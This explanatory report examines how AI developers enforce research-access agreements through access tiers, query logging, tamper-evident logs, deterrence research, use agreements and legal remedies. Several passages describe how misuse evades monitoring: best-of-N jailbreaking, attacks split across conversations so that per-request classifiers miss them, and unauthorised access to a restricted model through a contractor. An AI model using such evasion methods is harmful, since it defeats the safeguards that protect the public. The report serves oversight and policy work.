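# Enforcing the terms of research access to AI models: logs, sanctions and leak tracing

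## Background: what researchers are given and what they promise

Under tiered access, the developer of an AI model gives outside researchers different levels of access, depending on the risk and on how much it trusts them. The public gets a finished product with filters around it. Approved researchers may get an unreleased version, a version without the filters, or a view of the model's internal computations, and they sign an agreement about what they will do with it. Developers grant this access because outsiders sometimes find dangers that the company's own staff have missed, and because governments and customers put more trust in a test that the seller did not run. They limit it because it can also expose trade secrets or give a dangerous tool to someone who would misuse it.

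A developer's power to enforce such an agreement depends, before anything else, on what the researcher is holding.

### Depths of access

A large language model consists of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, retrain it and pass it on without the developer. The companies behind the strongest commercial models therefore mostly keep the weights on their own machines and offer hosted access, in which researchers send requests and the developer's computers run the model and return the answers. The developer can record each request and close the account. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, start from the principle that researchers should get the least access that suffices for their work, and then ask how much access that is.

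The shallowest kind of access, called black-box access, lets researchers send prompts to a model and receive its answers, usually through an application programming interface (API) that allows their own software to send thousands of questions. Bucknall and Trager concluded from a review of published papers and interviews with researchers that this was enough for many tests of what models can do. But testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so they may miss a dangerous ability that appears only in response to a prompt none of them thought of.

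A developer can also show testers a model's output probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a score for every token that could come next. Testers can use these scores to work out how likely the model is to pick a dangerous answer, instead of asking the same question many times. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a recipient may be able to infer a model's size and architecture from the scores.

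Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the researcher supplies. Testers want it because it can remove refusals that the developer trained in, which gives a better estimate of the worst the model could do. Deeper access may let researchers read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between question and answer. Researchers who study why a model behaves as it does often need to change these numbers as well as read them.

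Removing a model's safeguards changes what it will do, whatever level of access the researcher has. Developers make "helpful-only" versions, which answer any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving such a version to biology experts, who tried their own scenarios and judged how much it would help a novice. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help, received a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, along with the model's raw reasoning text (METR, 2026).

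Last comes a copy of the weights. It contains everything above, it works offline, and nobody can take it back.

Charnock and colleagues sort most of these into three increasing levels of access, AL1 to AL3. They match the levels to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

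| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, reasoning text, versions from different points in training, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Topics kept out of the training data, standing instructions to the model, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' verdicts | AL1 plus run-time settings and the methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
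| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to activations, fine-tuning towards an objective the researcher defines, direct access to the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

The ladder is an odd guide to enforcement because it ranks access by how much of a model's internal workings a researcher can see. Helpful-only versions reveal little of these, so they are at the lowest level, yet they are just what someone planning a cyberattack would want. The top level, AL3, does not list a copy of the weights, and Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can provide some of this access through an API without handing over the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts the same three levels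 but includes the weights in AL3. This difference matters for enforcement because a developer can log hosted access and shut it off, but can do neither once a researcher has a copy of the weights.

In practice, researchers get access at the lower levels. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues, working from public information, found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access (AL3) on a closed model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) likewise called access to model internals highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. Testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, compared with the 20 business days in the Code.

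In November 2026 OpenAI began a different experiment, in which outside researchers will work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four groups sending staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying four months under "scoped rules of access", and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of that.

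### What researchers promise

Most use agreements contain the same few promises. The researcher agrees to use the model only for the approved purpose, not to share it or the login, to keep it secure, to report anything that goes wrong, and to delete what remains at the end.

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers may use confidential information only for the agreed work, may not disclose it, and must set up procedures to prevent unauthorised use. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself. Testers also need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it. A researcher can therefore break the terms either by leaking a model or by publishing an unwelcome finding about it without approval,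 and the same penalties may apply to both.

The excerpts don't require researchers to report incidents or delete materials, though agreements over sensitive research data commonly require both. Researchers with hosted access have less to delete, and the nearest equivalent is closing their accounts on time. Hurel and colleagues list access that stays open after the agreed period as a separate risk. If researchers have a copy of the weights and promise to delete it, the developer has hardly any way to check that they did.

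### Carelessness, disloyalty and theft

People sometimes break access terms by accident. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that the security-testing firm Irregular had misconfigured a test environment that was supposed to be offline, and that an OpenAI model had then attacked a real website whose address happened to match the name of the fictional target.

Other breaches are deliberate, as when a signatory lends out a login, uses the model for private purposes, or hands over a file. Fortune (2026) wrote that in April 2026 a handful of people in a private online chat reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release. They reportedly managed this partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor.

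In the remaining cases the recipient is a victim too. Hurel and colleagues give an example from business software. In August 2025 thieves stole the access tokens of a trusted chatbot, Salesloft's Drift, and used them to take large volumes of customer data from other companies' accounts. A research group's credentials for an AI model could be stolen in the same way.

Hurel and colleagues group outside thieves and disloyal insiders together as "adversarial exploitation", separate from unintentional compromise. That makes sense for someone building defences, since both attackers want the same thing, but enforcement has to treat them differently. Insiders have signed an agreement and have careers to lose, but when the thief is an outsider who signed nothing, any penalty under the agreement falls on the person who was robbed and can at most encourage better security.

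The evidence from a breach often does not show which kind it was. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete weights were then shared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure, and from Meta's side it was a failure of protection. But the file alone does not show whether the uploader was a recipient or someone who had gained access to a recipient's copy.

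### Enforcement as a chain

Before a developer can punish a breach, someone has to notice it and someone has to connect it to a person or an institution. For hosted access, logs can do much of both jobs, because each request arrives through an account. For a copy of the weights the developer sees nothing until the copy surfaces somewhere, and then needs a mark in the file to tell one recipient's copy from another's. For a researcher who is weighing a breach, a simple model puts the steps together:

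Expected cost of a breach = P(detected) × P(traced) × P(punished) × size of the penalty

Each probability assumes that the step before it succeeded. If, purely for illustration, developers notice 10% of breaches, trace half of those and punish half of the ones they trace, the chance of punishment is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 2.5%. A penalty equivalent to a $200,000 loss for the researcher then has an expected cost of $5,000.

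By this calculation, doubling the penalty raises the expected cost as much as doubling the rate of detection does. But when one link is nearly zero, a higher penalty adds little. Suppose the developer sent identical copies of the weights to a hundred institutions, so its chance of tracing a leak is 1% instead of 50%. The chance of punishment falls to 0.05% and the expected cost to $100, and doubling the penalty adds only another $100. To get back to $5,000 by raising the penalty alone, the developer would have to set it at $10 million, which no individual researcher could pay and few universities would agree to. Marking the copies so that tracing works half the time again would restore the $5,000 without changing the penalty.

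The chance of punishment also rises with repeated misuse. At a 2.5% risk per breach, someone who misuses an account 28 times has about an even chance of being punished, whereas someone who copies the weights out needs to do it only once.

The formula also wrongly treats its terms as independent. Much detection depends on self-reporting. OpenAI, for example, learned of the Irregular incident because Irregular told it. If the first partner to report itself loses its contract, the next has a reason to keep quiet, so a harsher penalty can lower the rate of detection. Nor does the formula fit accidental breaches, since a tester who misconfigures a server by mistake hasn't weighed the penalty beforehand. The threat of a penalty can help prevent such mistakes only by prompting the institution to set up its systems more carefully.

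### Certainty and severity

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard version of this view in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). In his account, a person offends when the expected benefit, after allowing for the chance and size of punishment, exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Authorities can therefore make up for catching fewer offenders by punishing them more heavily. Catching people costs more than raising a fine, so in theory the cheapest policy is to catch few offenders and fine them heavily.

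Research on actual offenders gives little support to that policy. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, reviewing the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found that the certainty of being caught deters far more effectively than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening already long prison sentences adds little deterrence. The evidence concerned the chance of apprehension, with little on the chance of conviction or punishment afterward. It therefore supports detection and tracing in the chain above, but leaves the third link largely untested. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary similarly concluded in *Criminal Deterrence* (2017) that more police reduce crime, and found weaker evidence that harsher sentences do.

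Making punishment certain has not always worked either. Hawaii's HOPE programme promptly jailed people on probation for a short time after each failed drug test, and Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (2009) that new arrests fell by about half. Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues then tested the approach in four other states and found no clear reduction in arrests compared with ordinary probation (*Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, 2016).

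The studies above all concern crime, much of it by young men with little to lose. Researchers with access to an AI model are few, known by name and dependent on their reputations, so a modest sanction that is likely to be imposed would probably deter them more than it deters those offenders. This is a guess from the researchers' circumstances that the studies did not test.

### Counting what nobody saw

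A provider that reports three violations among a thousand researchers may have had few violations, or it may have missed most of them. Three reports imply three or four actual violations if the provider detects 90% of them, but about 300 if it detects 1%.

Trends in recorded violations mislead in the same way. Suppose a provider has 300 breaches a year and detects 1% of them. It then installs monitoring that catches 20% and deters enough people to halve the breaches. Recorded violations rise from 3 to 30, although actual breaches have fallen to 150. To tell whether a low count reflects good compliance or poor detection, a provider needs to estimate its detection rate, for instance by auditing a random sample of projects in depth or by staging breaches and counting how many its staff notice.

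The public record of breaches is even thinner for AI models. Hurel and colleagues observe that disclosure of incidents involving the most advanced models remains limited and that no comprehensive framework for reporting them exists. The Mythos breach might well have stayed out of the public record if the group responsible had kept quiet. According to The Next Web, the group had used the model regularly since getting in, and the story came out on 21 April because its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic then said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

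## Logging queries and experiments

A developer that hosts its own model can record every request. To build a case against a particular researcher from that record, the developer also has to know who was using the account, keep the right details for long enough, pick out the few requests that matter and have someone judge them.

### From an account to a case

Before any research starts, the developer links the account to a person. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal.

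This establishes who opened the account, but someone else may be using it now. Software usually identifies itself with an API key, a secret string sent with each request, and anyone who copies it can pass for the account holder. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens Claude's safeguards for approved security professionals, therefore restricts keys. In Anthropic's own console, the lowest of its three tiers accepts only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will accept none. The two higher tiers, for teams that attack systems with the owner's permission, already require customers to turn keys off and allow at most 75 and 25 users respectively. OpenAI's equivalent programme, first called Trusted Access for Cyber and now Daybreak, requires individual members to own a physical security key.

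Both companies also forbid members to pass their access on to customers without approval. OpenAI limits Daybreak to the organisation, workspace and project named in the approval. Without such rules, a firm could resell its access, and all its customers would appear in the log as that firm.

For each event, the provider can store metadata (who, when, which model, how much) and content (the text or files). What it can record depends on the depth of access.

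| Access | What the provider can record | What it cannot see, or rarely keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Both texts, model version, settings, filter verdicts | What the researcher does with the answers |
| Output probabilities | The request and the scores returned | Whether someone uses the scores to train a copy |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples, settings, every resulting version | The purpose of the examples |
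| Reading or changing activations | The prompt, the layers requested, any edits | The numbers themselves, which take up too much space |
| Jobs in a hosted environment | Code, input data, start and end times | Work done elsewhere with the results |
| Exported files | Name, size, a copy, who approved the export | Later copies |
| A copy of the weights | The download | Everything afterwards |

Activations are hard to log because they take up a lot of space. If a model has 80 layers and each computes 8,192 numbers per token, storing them at two bytes per number takes about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a 1,000-token prompt. The prompt itself takes up a few kilobytes. It makes more sense to record the prompt, the model version and the layers requested, and to recompute the activations if a dispute arises.

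The developer's logging stops when the weights reach the researcher's own machine, because the researcher then controls the software that runs the model. The developer could supply a program that reports every prompt, but the researcher could load the weights into a different program or run them on a computer with no internet connection. A use agreement can require the researcher to keep logs, but in an investigation that evidence would come from the person under suspicion. Hurel and colleagues recommend secure enclaves and "no-export environments" for work with weights. Researchers can then study the weights without taking them away, and the provider can go on logging.

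Software screens the log first. A simple rule can flag a login from an unexpected country or a sudden jump in requests. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained to recognise harmful requests, scores the text. Both can miss misuse if they check requests one at a time. In an example from The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may look like preparation for an attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards.

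Monitoring a large volume of requests can also produce far more false alarms than real cases. Suppose researchers send a million requests a day, of which 10 are real misuse, and a classifier catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. It raises about 1,000 false alarms and 9 true ones, so a reviewer reads roughly 112 flagged requests for each real case. The ratio may be worse for safety testers, because their work involves sending the kind of prompt that sets off a classifier. Comparing their activity with the approved project would be more useful. A question about growing viruses from someone approved to test software would be a stronger warning sign than another attempted hack.

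Finally, a human reviewer reads the flagged requests, may ask the researcher to explain them, and closes the alert or opens a case. The provider also needs to set the relevant records aside before they would normally be deleted. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep a flagged session for up to two years.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Researchers accused of misuse based on a log could claim that the developer had edited it. A dishonest employee could also delete evidence of a friend's misuse. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable, though it doesn't prevent them.

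The tool for this is a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, its hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data that share one. In a hash chain, each hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it. Here is a log of one short session, with H standing for the hash function:

| Entry | Event | Hash |
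|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, researcher logs in | h1 = H(entry 1) |
| 2 | 09:05, researcher sends a prompt | h2 = H(h1, entry 2) |
| 3 | 09:20, researcher exports a file | h3 = H(h2, entry 3) |
| 4 | 09:30, researcher logs out | h4 = H(h3, entry 4) |

If someone rewrites entry 3 to hide the export, it no longer matches h3. The forger can calculate a new h3, but then h4 is wrong and has to be replaced too. The chain is then consistent again, and nobody could detect the change from the log alone. The forgery fails only if someone else, such as the researcher's university, already has a copy of the original h4. A copy of the last hash protects the whole log, however many entries it has.

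Checking a chain is laborious, though. To confirm entry 1 against h4, an auditor has to work through entries 2, 3 and 4, and so gets to read them. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs:

- Hash each entry separately: a = H(entry 1), b = H(entry 2), c = H(entry 3), d = H(entry 4).
- Hash the results in pairs: ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d).
- Hash the two pairs together: root = H(ab, cd).

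To prove that the log contains entry 3, the log's keeper gives the auditor that entry and two hashes, d and ab. The auditor calculates c from the entry, cd from c and d, and the root from ab and cd, then compares the result with a copy of the root received earlier. The auditor never sees the other three entries. Each entry should include a random number, or the auditor could guess a short entry and test the guess against its hash. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes.

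Neither method helps if the software never recorded an event or recorded it wrongly, and both depend on someone outside holding a hash. Anthropic describes its record of which reviewers have opened customers' conversations as a "tamper-proof log" that reviewers cannot suppress or modify, and leaves the technical details to a white paper. This protects customers against a rogue reviewer, but protecting them against the company itself would require someone outside Anthropic to hold a hash of the log.

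### What current programmes keep

Until June 2026, Anthropic's business customers could arrange zero data retention even for its strongest models, so that the company stored neither prompts nor answers. Since 9 June it has kept both for 30 days for what it calls Covered Models. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six, all versions of Fable or Mythos. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for instance when an automated system has flagged something.

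Anthropic keeps data from server-side code execution for up to 30 days, but uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them or they expire. Flagged sessions can be kept for up to two years, even under zero data retention.

The Cyber Verification Program requires data retention for membership, and by default people review the automated flags. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock does not yet support this human review, so for now Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from data retention. Customers who use Claude through Google Cloud's Agent Platform have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

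OpenAI says its cyber programme likewise does not give members zero data retention by default. Projects in the programme that use GPT-6 Cyber must also list their network addresses in advance, so a stolen login should not work from elsewhere.

The terms for biology are vaguer. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on topics that could serve both medicine and weapons. OpenAI promises to "monitor closely for potential abuse" under the program, but does not say how long it keeps records or who reads them. Anthropic is setting up a programme with the US government that will let life-science professionals use its Mythos-class models. Since these are Covered Models, the 30-day rule applies to them by default.

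OpenAI and Anthropic are both moving towards monitoring that shows their own staff less. In August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across a customer's conversations, which stay on the customer's machines or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI staff learn the category and severity of an alert but do not see the conversation. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic has since announced a similar option for eligible companies. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store the logs in their own cloud account and alerts go to the customer's own staff,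 with no human review required at Anthropic.

### When the developer can read its critics' work

Anthropic designed that option with more than 100 corporate customers, who wanted to protect data such as bank records and legal files. Safety researchers worry instead about the company storing their work, because it is also the company they are studying.

When a researcher tests whether a model lies about its own mistakes, the developer's log contains the prompts, the failed attempts, the idea behind them and eventually the result, all before publication. The developer could change the model so that nobody can reproduce the finding, prepare a rebuttal, or find a reason to end the researcher's access. Even if it does none of this, a researcher who fears it may pick a safer topic. The fear is more reasonable when the developer also has to approve publication, as in OpenAI's contracts with testers.

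Deleting logs after 30 days gives researchers only limited protection. It stops a developer from searching through old projects for something to use against a critic, but the developer can still read the work as it happens. Short retention also weakens enforcement, because if a breach comes to light in the third month and nothing was flagged at the time, the conversations will already have been deleted.

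Reviewing conversations only after an alert protects most customers' confidentiality. It could do little for safety testers, because their normal work constantly sets off alerts, and a developer that reads every flagged conversation may end up reading most of the project. OpenAI's new design would avoid this by showing staff only the type of alert, but they then can't easily tell a legitimate test from an attack. Customers who want to appeal can choose to share the conversation, but this means giving up confidentiality while they are in dispute with OpenAI.

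A neutral custodian, such as a university consortium or a public body, could hold the logs and release them only under agreed conditions, but neither company's scheme does this. Letting customers store their own logs works well when the offender is an outsider with a stolen password or a single dishonest employee, because the institution wants to catch them too. It works badly when the institution itself is breaking the terms, because it then holds the evidence against itself.

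The developer could compute a hash of each request as it arrives and keep only the hash, while the custodian keeps the text. In a dispute, the custodian would produce the relevant entries, and the developer could use the hashes to check that they were complete and unaltered without reading any others. The agreement would have to treat a refusal to produce them as a breach. The developer's computers would still process each prompt to answer it, so researchers would be relying on the developer's promise not to store the text.

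### What the log misses

Logs record activity by account, so they can't distinguish between people who share one. Two students may use one login because applying for a second takes two weeks, and the log will then show their work as one researcher's. Borrowed credentials and incomplete logs both caused trouble at UK Biobank, a large British store of health data. Seat limits and identity checks can make account sharing worse if they make it harder to add a colleague than to lend a password. Anthropic lets members add people without a new application, up to the tier's limit, which removes one reason to share accounts.

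Alerts also tend to come too late. A filter can block an answer before it reaches the researcher, but a pattern spread over forty requests becomes visible only at the thirtieth or fortieth, when the researcher already has most of the answers. Suspending the account then prevents further misuse but doesn't recover those answers. Logging is therefore best suited to slow misuse that depends on continued access, such as collecting millions of answers to train a competing model. Hurel and colleagues recommend reviewing patterns of queries to stop outsiders from piecing together how a model works.

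### Does being logged change behaviour?

Logging may also deter people from breaking the rules. The clearest evidence comes from *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022), which studied a large academic medical centre whose monitoring system flagged staff for opening the records of patients they were not treating and had no permission to see. Between 1 January and 31 July 2018 it flagged 444 employees. On the night of the access, 219 of them received an email saying that the hospital had identified an access with no known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, and then disciplined all the offenders it had identified.

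During the trial, 4 of the 219 employees who got the warning email (2%) opened a record without authorisation again, compared with 90 of the 225 who did not get it (40%). Those 90 employees committed 326 repeat violations, 313 of which involved the patient whose record the employee had opened the first time, as did all four in the warned group.

The monitoring system covered both groups equally, so logging alone did not stop two in five of the unwarned staff from doing it again. The difference was that the warned staff knew someone had noticed. This fits research on crime, in which the certainty of being caught matters more than the size of the punishment.

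The study's title calls it nonrandomized, but its methods section says that the hospital selected the warned employees at random. The same section includes an unrelated sentence about Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, which looks like a leftover from another paper. One of the study's three authors worked for Protenus, a company that sells patient-privacy monitoring to hospitals. The gap between 2% and 40% is too wide to be due to chance, but if the hospital did not choose at random, the two groups may have differed from the start. The study also can't show whether employees stopped out of fear or because the warning taught them the rule. Some may have thought they were allowed to look up a relative's test results, and stopped when they learned that they weren't.

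Like the hospital staff, researchers with access to AI models have jobs to lose and work under their own names on a system that records them. The hospital result probably carries over best to small, repeated breaches, such as running a private project on a research account or continuing to log in after a project has ended.

The trial is a poor guide to serious offences. Everyone in it had already broken the rules once, so it measured second offences and could not show whether monitoring discourages the first. Someone who copies out weights or obtains a dangerous answer may offend only once. A determined employee could also have switched to a colleague's login after the email, and that would have looked like a success in the trial. People planning a theft are more likely to take that trouble than people curious about a neighbour's health.

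Accuracy also matters, because AI researchers who received a warning for each false alarm would soon learn to ignore the warnings. The hospital's rule was easy to check, and every flagged access turned out to be a breach.

Sending more warnings or watching more closely may not help either. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at one medical centre in Taiwan, found that the certainty of punishment had less effect on staff's intention to comply when they perceived more monitoring. Perhaps reminding people that they will be caught adds little if they already feel watched. The survey measured stated intentions and used a convenience sample, so it is weaker evidence than the hospital trial. It recommends telling staff that monitoring takes place and keeping it as unintrusive as possible.

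OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the closest equivalent in AI to the hospital's email. When an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly score as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. The hospital emailed the individual the same night, after a single offence, whereas OpenAI warns the organisation as a whole after repeated offences, and the person responsible may never see the warning. A developer could test whether the difference matters by repeating the hospital's trial on minor breaches, directly warning a random half of the researchers involved and comparing how many in each half reoffended.

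## Use agreements and the legal cost of breaking them

A warning email works only if a heavier sanction can follow. A developer can close an account without going to court, but it needs a legal claim to recover money, make a university delete a file or stop a stranger from passing on leaked weights. It will usually look for that claim first in the use agreement.

Four documents show how much these agreements vary. UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022) covers health data on 500,000 British volunteers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires a Data Use Certification, last updated in January 2025, from researchers who want genetic data from its controlled collections. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* set the terms for researchers who received the LLaMA weights in 2023. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form summarises the terms for that model's weights. AlphaFold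 3 predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules.

### Clause by clause

The two data providers tie access to a single approved project. NIH grants it for a year at a time and requires a new request for any new use of the data. Meta allowed any non-commercial research, with exceptions such as military work and surveillance. Google also allows non-commercial use in general. A narrow purpose is easier to enforce because the provider can compare what a researcher did with the written proposal. Meta would have had to prove that a project was commercial or fell under one of the exceptions.

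Who signs the agreement also affects who can be sued for breaking it. UK Biobank contracts with the institution, and the lead researcher signs only to confirm having read the terms. Under UK Biobank's earlier *Material Transfer Agreement for data and/or samples* (2012), the lead researcher was also a party. UK Biobank can no longer bring a contract claim against the individual, but the institution has more money and is responsible for its researchers' conduct. NIH's agreement binds both the institution and the lead researcher, who must be a permanent employee at the level of a tenure-track professor or senior scientist, so a student cannot sign for a project. Researchers accepted Meta's licence by clicking a button. If a doctoral student clicked without authority to sign for the university, Meta could probably have sued only the student for breach of contract.

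UK Biobank bans recipients from passing its material to others, while NIH requires written approval. Google allows AlphaFold 3 files to be shared only within the recipient's organisation, and puts a unique identifier in each file so that it can connect the file to a request. Boston University goes further and tells each AlphaFold 3 user on its computing cluster to request a personal copy, which keeps the identifier tied to one person.

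Meta's licence was surprisingly loose about redistribution. It let researchers "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for their own non-commercial research, and specified the notice that copies had to carry. It did prohibit transferring or sublicensing the licence itself. Someone who gave the weights to a colleague at another university could have argued that this was permitted distribution, though the argument would be much harder for someone who put them on a public file-sharing network. The licence also defined the "Software" as programs, algorithms and code, without mentioning weights, which would have given a defendant another argument.

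The agreements differ as much on what happens after something goes wrong:

| | NIH | UK Biobank | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an incident | Within 24 hours, then a written report within 3 business days | Within 24 hours, including suspected near misses | No duty |
| Audit | NIH may investigate, and users must cooperate | After a suspected serious incident, at most once a year | No right |
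| Deletion | At the end of the project, except an encrypted minimum to support the findings | At the end, with written confirmation | No duty |
| Money | No indemnity; each side is liable for its own losses | Limited to the access fees, but unlimited for leaks and some other breaches | Researcher covers Meta's losses from claims and investigations |
| Penalty for breach | NIH may suspend or revoke access to all its controlled genetic data | UK Biobank may end the agreement, bar the institution indefinitely and tell funders and regulators | Licence ends automatically |
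| Courts | None named | England and Wales | San Mateo County, California |

Meta AI said it chose a non-commercial licence and case-by-case approval to prevent misuse. But the licence required no particular security, so a university might not have breached it if a hacker stole the weights. UK Biobank requires a written security policy, trained staff and a named person in charge. NIH holds institutions to NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information. According to COGR's *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025), written for US research institutions, an institution can fall short of parts of the standard if it has done its best and has a plan to fix the gaps. A security clause gives the provider a claim against a careless institution, even when someone else stole the data.

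The 24-hour reporting deadline starts when the institution notices the incident, so it never starts for an institution that never checks. But once someone has noticed, failing to report is itself a breach, and often easier to prove than the leak, because internal emails will show who knew and when.

Under the 2022 text of its audit clause, UK Biobank can inspect an institution only if it reasonably believes that a serious incident has occurred, so it cannot audit a random sample to find out how common breaches are. Deletion clauses are also hard to enforce without inspections. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), about 700 institutions with expired agreements had not confirmed that they had deleted their data. The duty to delete outlasts the agreement, and the committee wants to audit a selection of deletions. When Meta's licence ended, by contrast, the researcher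 lost permission to use the weights, but the licence did not require the researcher to erase them.

Under NIH's *Genomic Data User Code of Conduct* (2025), a researcher can lose access for breaking any one term. Google's request form lists no penalty, but it states that the company keeps download records for investigations and to enforce the terms. A breach can also affect later applications. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, for a model that analyses DNA, requires users to confirm that Google has never ended their access for breaking its terms.

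### Damages need a loss

If a developer can prove that a researcher leaked a model's weights, contract damages in English and American law aim to put the developer in the position it would have been in had the researcher kept the agreement. They do not normally punish the researcher. The developer can't recover the cost of training the model, which it would have paid anyway, but it can recover lost sales if it shows that customers used the leaked copy instead of paying. Meta would have had trouble showing lost sales from the LLaMA leak, because it gave the model to researchers free of charge.

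Much of the harm that developers restrict access to prevent would fall on other people. If criminals used a leaked model to defraud pensioners, the pensioners would lose the money, and the developer could not claim it for them under its contract with the researcher. An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, helps only if the victims sue the developer. Meta's licence would then have required the researcher to cover Meta's losses, but the researcher would be unlikely to have the money.

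UK Biobank could prove greater losses. After volunteers' data appeared for sale on a Chinese website in April 2026, it emailed about 313,000 participants, posted letters to about 112,000 more and closed its research platform. Assuming an invented price of £1 a letter, the letters alone would have cost about £112,000. The institutions involved might reply that the closure, a much larger cost, was not their doing. UK Biobank closed the platform at the government's request and would not reopen it until it had an output check, which it could have installed earlier.

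An institution's liability to UK Biobank also depends on the type of breach. If the institution fails to publish its findings or return its results, its liability is limited to the usual cap, the access fee, and the agreement excludes claims for lost reputation. Neither restriction applies if it uses participants' data for an unapproved study, shares the data without permission, tries to identify a participant or causes a security incident.

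English courts can sometimes award damages without proof of lost income. In *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), the UK Supreme Court accepted that damages could equal the fee the parties would have negotiated for releasing one of them from its promise. This applies only when the breach takes away a valuable asset that the promise protected, and the court gave confidentiality agreements as an example. A developer that normally sells licences to its weights could cite its prices, but one that refuses to share them with anyone would find it harder to name a plausible fee.

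### Agreed sums and penalties

The parties can avoid arguing over losses by fixing a sum in advance. The social media company X did this in its 2024 terms of service, which set a charge of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who breaks the rules and views more than a million in a day. UK Biobank, NIH and Meta set no such sum.

Courts will not enforce every sum that a contract sets for a breach. In California, a sum in a business contract stands unless the party challenging it shows that it was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it, and judges look for a reasonable relationship to the loss the parties could have expected. English courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The company running the car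 park had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available.

This makes it hard to use Becker's cheap policy of rare but heavy fines, which in the earlier example meant a penalty of $10 million instead of $200,000 to make up for poor tracing. A judge looks at the harm the breach caused, and the developer's difficulty in catching other people doesn't make this researcher's leak any more harmful. English courts allow some deterrence, but a penalty fifty times the likely loss would probably fail. A moderate sum, based on the cost of investigating a leak and telling the people affected, would be more likely to be upheld.

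### Injunctions

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and anyone who disobeys it risks a fine or prison. It suits leaks better than damages do, because a court can grant it before the harm occurs. If a departing researcher has copied the weights to a personal drive, a court can order the drive's return before anyone else has a copy.

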